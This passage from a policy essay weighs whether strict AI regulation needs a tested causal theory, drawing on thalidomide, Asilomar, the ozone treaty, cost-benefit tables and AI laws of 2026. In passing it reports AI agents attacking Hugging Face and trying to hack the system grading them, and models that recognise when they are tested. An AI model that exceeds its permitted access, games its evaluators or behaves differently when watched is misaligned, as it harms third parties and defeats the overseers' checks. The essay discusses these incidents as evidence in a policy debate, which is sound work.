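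Patel's own proposal works better against misuse than against loss of control. A ban on launching cyberattacks can deter a person who is considering one. It does much less when no person intends the attack, as in the incidents of 2026, although the threat of punishment might make developers more careful.

### Can an analogy teach through its differences?

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use the nuclear analogy and replies to its critics. She accepts most of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons, but says they misunderstand what the analogy is for. Few of the researchers who use it want to copy a nuclear institution exactly. Some borrow concepts, as in a proposal that rival powers could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers it runs on. Others use nuclear history to make radical ideas respectable, since the American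 government once seriously considered giving up its nuclear monopoly.

The history can also serve as a warning, because Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the bomb from inside Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded laboratories in the world. Ord concludes that an AI company can't count on building a powerful system first and making it safe later, because its ideas would leak to rivals within about two years at most, leaving almost no time for the safety work. Hatz argues that a difference between nuclear weapons and AI can be as instructive as a similarity. For example, researchers who find that IAEA inspections would fail for software have learned to look at chips instead.

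This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defense of using the analogy to justify a policy. If a nuclear rule worked because plutonium is scarce and detectable, its success is no evidence that a similar rule would work for software. Hatz's sample is also skewed toward her conclusion, because she included only studies that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and made recommendations, which would leave out researchers who looked for lessons and found none.

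The studies of domestic safety rules in her review are the most optimistic. They recommend independent audits, reports of accidents and near-misses, and a requirement that developers show risks stay below a set level. Many of them draw on aviation, medicine and finance as well as nuclear power, and regulators in those fields have never had anything as exact as a critical mass.

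## Can strict AI regulation be justified without a causal theory?

Drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market without knowing how it would hurt anyone, so drug regulation is a direct test of premise 3, the claim that strict regulation needs a tested causal theory. The first rules on genetic engineering and the treaty to protect the ozone layer also test this claim, because governments adopted both before scientists had the full explanation.

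### Drugs, DNA and the ozone layer

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, held it up for more than a year because the safety data were poor. She had no theory that the drug harmed unborn children. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and about 10,000 babies worldwide were found to be affected. Biologists did not identify the protein through which thalidomide causes these defects until 2010.

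In 1962 Congress required companies to show in controlled trials that a drug works, on top of an older requirement to show that it is safe. A trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, so it can reveal a harm that nobody can explain, or show that a theory is wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989 a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

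The fear behind the drug rules was justified, but the rules have serious drawbacks. A new drug typically takes about a decade to develop and costs around a billion dollars or more, including the money spent on failed drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Some American patients died while waiting for drugs that Europeans could already buy.

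Biologists had much less evidence of danger when they restricted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. No one had made such bacteria yet, so there were no observed cases of harm.

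In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they guessed were more dangerous. Some experiments needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded.

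The full halt lasted only about seven months, but the rules inconvenienced researchers for years. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British germ warfare center to use a laboratory secure enough for its work on the human insulin gene. The fear proved largely wrong. Experiments kept showing no harm, the institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years, and nobody has traced an epidemic to an accident of the kind the meeting discussed.

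Scientists had a causal theory of ozone loss before they had reliable estimates of its size. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would free their chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Four reports from the US National Academy of Sciences between 1976 and 1984 put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7%, then 16%, then 5–9%, then 2–4%. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

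Scientists had not settled the cause of the ozone hole when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements soon confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. The chlorine destroyed ozone through reactions on the surface of ice clouds, and earlier models had left these reactions out. The US government estimated that the treaty would cost Americans tens of billions of dollars over many decades and bring benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, worth more than a hundred times as much. Countries later banned CFCs almost completely, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

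Premise 3 is false as a general rule unless all three policies were mistakes. But an objector can defend a more modest version, that a regulator without a causal theory needs either direct evidence of serious harm or a rule that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. The Asilomar rules had the weakest evidence behind them, and they were also the least burdensome and the easiest to undo. Governments regulated drugs and CFCs more heavily, but they could point to injured children and a hole in the ozone layer.

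Drug regulation also works because the company can produce the missing evidence. A trial exposes a few thousand people to a drug to protect millions. AI developers can run similar trials for some kinds of misuse, but not for loss of control. We also can't infer from three famous cases, one of them a false alarm, how often precaution is worthwhile.

### Does the law already require precaution?

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay action against serious harm. Governments endorsed a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is about environmental damage and calls only for "cost-effective measures". The principle is also in the European Union's treaties, but its standing in international law is less settled. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward making it customary law,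 which would bind countries that had never agreed to it.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further and argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. They also rely on the general agreement that the risk is not zero, which is too weak to support a legal duty because almost nothing has zero risk. Their stronger evidence is that many experts consider the risk more than trivial. Even if a court accepted all this, it would still have to decide which rules the duty requires.

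A European court has set a more useful test. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued, arguing that nobody had proved this happened. The court upheld the ban in 2002, ruling that authorities may act before they have full proof, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. After the break-ins of 2026, the risk of AI agents attacking computer systems probably meets this test. It is much less clear that the risk of extinction meets it.

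Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues for acting under uncertainty, and his argument doesn't rely on international law. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Tokson points out that policymakers have dealt with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although nobody could calculate those risks exactly. He grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these. For such cases he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

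Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, which is a well-known problem. Taken literally, it would forbid almost any technology for which someone can describe a fatal accident. It also provides no way to choose between two options with the same worst case. For example, building advanced AI might kill everyone, but so might a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. Tokson avoids the first problem by applying maximin only to a "nontrivial" risk, but judging whether a risk is nontrivial still requires estimating its probability.

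Tokson thinks experts can do this by breaking an extinction scenario into parts, finding precedents for each part and multiplying the probabilities. He suggests chess programs as a precedent for superhuman ability, a system that deleted the data it was supposed to sort as one for unintended aims, and the native animals wiped out by invasive species as one for extinction. These precedents make each step easier to imagine. But Tokson doesn't assign a probability to any of them, and it is hard to see how one could be derived from, for example, the extinctions caused by invasive species.

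### What may a state impose on people who disagree?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome AI rules on grounds of legitimacy, since reasonable people can reject the beliefs behind them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that the need for an explanation grows with the burden a policy imposes, and grows further when some people bear much more of it than others. A ban on openly released models, for instance, would fall mainly on the companies and researchers who depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to a company using forecasts of existential risk for its own decisions.

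Amodei drew much the same distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes, in a passage quoted by the engineer Glenn Lockwood, that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs" itself, but that regulation imposes costs on many others too. He also criticizes people who called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. Lockwood, however, thinks legislation is the only solution, because one careless company can undo the caution of all the others.

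Tokson answers that the legitimacy principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. The history of ozone regulation supports him, since in 1986 reasonable people could still doubt that CFCs would do much damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor have some philosophical support from John Rawls, whose work made this idea of legitimacy famous. He thought that citizens deciding basic political questions should rely on the conclusions of science only where these are not controversial.

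The principle has a deeper difficulty when the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. A company that trains a powerful model also acts on a controversial belief, that the model will stay under control. If that belief is wrong, other people may die, so leaving the company alone protects its freedom but may endanger them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that state coercion needs more justification than private risk-taking. That is a common liberal view, but liberal states also restrict people who endanger others, even when those people deny the danger. So the principle is better read as requiring public reasons, with stronger reasons for more burdensome rules, than as giving a veto to anyone who disagrees.

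### Delay can also kill

Precaution can also count against regulation. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease. If advanced AI would cure some of those diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths, as delays in drug approval did. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

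The size of this loss depends on exactly what the government slows down. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, observes that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using today's models, which scientists have barely begun to exploit. A pause would therefore sacrifice less, but there would still be some loss because some cures may need better models.

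People who want to regulate AI must meet the standard of evidence they ask of others. But a promised cure for cancer in 2033 is, like a predicted catastrophe, a forecast about systems that don't exist, and nobody has a tested theory of either. If uncertainty is a reason to discount the catastrophe, it is also a reason to discount any benefits of AI beyond those that current models provide.

### Putting a price on a scenario

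Insurers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they cover something new. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues borrow from them in *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for turning stories about AI disasters into estimates that officials can use. One group writes detailed scenarios, including what causes what and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how often each scenario would occur and how much damage it would do. Officials combine the results. In the simplest case,

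expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly chance × damage) over all the scenarios.

If underwriters estimated that Amodei's botnet had a 1% chance per year of occurring and would cause $300 billion in damage, for example, it would add $3 billion a year to the total expected loss. A rule that cost $200 million a year would then pay for itself if it prevented 7% of that $3 billion, whether or not AI could ever cause extinction.

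Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that a story doesn't get a high probability just for being vivid. They also want to counter the habit of assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst one possible. The underwriters would still be guessing, because insurers normally correct their prices when claims come in, and no AI catastrophe has yet produced any. The method is most promising for disasters in the billions of dollars, where smaller incidents can provide some data, and least promising for extinction. It would also tie each number to a sequence of events that critics could examine, which is closer to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask for than a single probability of doom.

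### A disclosure rule and a pause

Some policies are worth adopting whatever the probability of catastrophe turns out to be. An example with invented numbers shows how to recognize them. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. A disclosure rule costs companies $200 million and removes 5% of the risk, because outsiders spot some mistakes in time. A two-year pause costs $2 trillion in delayed benefits and removes 40% of the risk. Then

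net benefit = p × s × L − C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, s the share of that risk the policy removes, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the policy.

| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of disclosure | Net benefit of a pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $0.3 billion | −$1,996 billion |
| 0.1% | $4.8 billion | −$1,960 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | −$1,600 billion |
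| 10% | $500 billion | $2,000 billion |

The disclosure rule is worth adopting in every row of the table. Its benefits exceed its costs whenever p is above 0.004%, so a government could adopt it without deciding which forecasters to believe. The pause breaks even only at 5% and becomes better than disclosure at about 5.7%, so the case for it depends heavily on the disputed value of p.

The result also depends on the value we place on lives. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The loss is then $80,000 trillion, and the pause breaks even at a probability of about 0.006%, so it passes in every row. But we should value lives lost through delay at the same rate. If advanced AI would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths, a two-year pause would lead to 1.2 million more deaths, which adds $12 trillion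 to its cost. The break-even probability rises to 0.044%, and the pause again fails in the first row.

The effect of the pause is also a guess. If rivals abroad carried on and the pause removed only 4% of the risk, the probability of catastrophe would have to be 50% for the pause to break even in the original example. Disclosure is less sensitive to this guess, but at a probability of 0.01% it must still remove at least 2% of the risk to break even, and a report that nobody checks might remove none.

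### The laws in force

At the end of 2026, the laws that apply to the most capable models are mostly closer to the disclosure rule than to the pause. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The routes to such harm that it lists include help with weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. The state doesn't have to show how likely these harms are, because the law mainly requires companies to write down what they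 do about them.

A rule this light can miss a lot. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that it requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone.

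New York and Illinois have since passed laws broadly similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The legislators behind these laws don't consider them sufficient. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing AI development and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

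The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation and a single European market. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act classifies some of these models as posing a "systemic risk", based partly on a compute threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

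Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly confront human extinction, but its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. The Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a company that refuses, so the Act includes strict regulation in the sense used here. The Commission can demand extra safety measures only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That is a much lower standard than requiring a tested causal theory, but a forecaster's hunch would not meet it.

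The United States has no comparable federal law. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, but none of the main federal attempts to override those laws has been a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors now wants it to leave stronger state laws in place. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six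 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws that are not specific to AI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state has to prove only claims about one company's conduct and one incident, which is far easier than proving a theory of catastrophe. But a lawsuit like this comes after the harm, so it could not remedy an extinction.

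Two days later Newsom proposed going well beyond SB 53. His plan, still a proposal, would set minimum safety standards, require outside oversight, cap the use of AI to improve AI, and let the state shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### Paying for the option to slow down

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask for a pause. By late July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed it, and by mid-September the total was 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

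The petition's evidence is modest. It says that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and that there is "a real risk" of it outpacing people's ability to understand or control AI. In a personal comment, one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The petition's case doesn't depend on that comparison, because preparing to slow down requires much less justification than actually slowing down.

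The earlier example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a world where the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is only 0.1%. The average is 1.09%, so a pause now would lose about $1.6 trillion on balance. But suppose $5 billion buys the tools to pause later, and tests will reveal in time which world we live in. The government would then pause only in the dangerous world, where a pause gains $2 trillion. The expected gain is

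0.1 × $2,000 billion − $5 billion = $195 billion.

If the tests caught the danger only half the time, the gain would still be $95 billion. If they never caught it, the $5 billion would be wasted. The argument for the petition therefore depends on getting a warning before the catastrophe, and models that recognize when someone is testing them make that less certain.

Amodei goes further and now supports slowing AI development. In his September essay, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

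Amodei extrapolates from an incident and a trend. He takes the agents' misbehavior as given and asks what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. This is better evidence than a scenario with no precedent, and it would probably satisfy the European court's test for the risk of a large cyberattack. But it doesn't establish his timetable of 6 to 12 months, and he assumes developers won't have fixed the faults by then.

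The first step in Dario Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which may require the US government to waive antitrust rules (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)). The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Infobae points out lets others watch the company but doesn't slow it down.

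On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include the government power to block unsafe models, which he had already backed in June, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

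A short wait can be as hard to justify as a long pause. Ninety days is about an eighth of two years, and if it cost an eighth as much and removed an eighth as much risk, it would break even at the same 5%. It would be easier to justify if the first weeks of testing found most of the problems. Amodei's rule on blocking releases avoids some of this difficulty because the evidence would concern a particular model, as a drug trial concerns a particular drug. Regulators would still have to decide what result counts as unsafe.

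The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little, and he says Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it actually uses. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain how he would find out.

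Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Because a permanent ban gives up all the benefits of such systems, its supporters need to show either that catastrophe is highly probable or that what it would destroy is extremely valuable. They also need a way to tell in advance which systems are, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control", and no test can yet do that.
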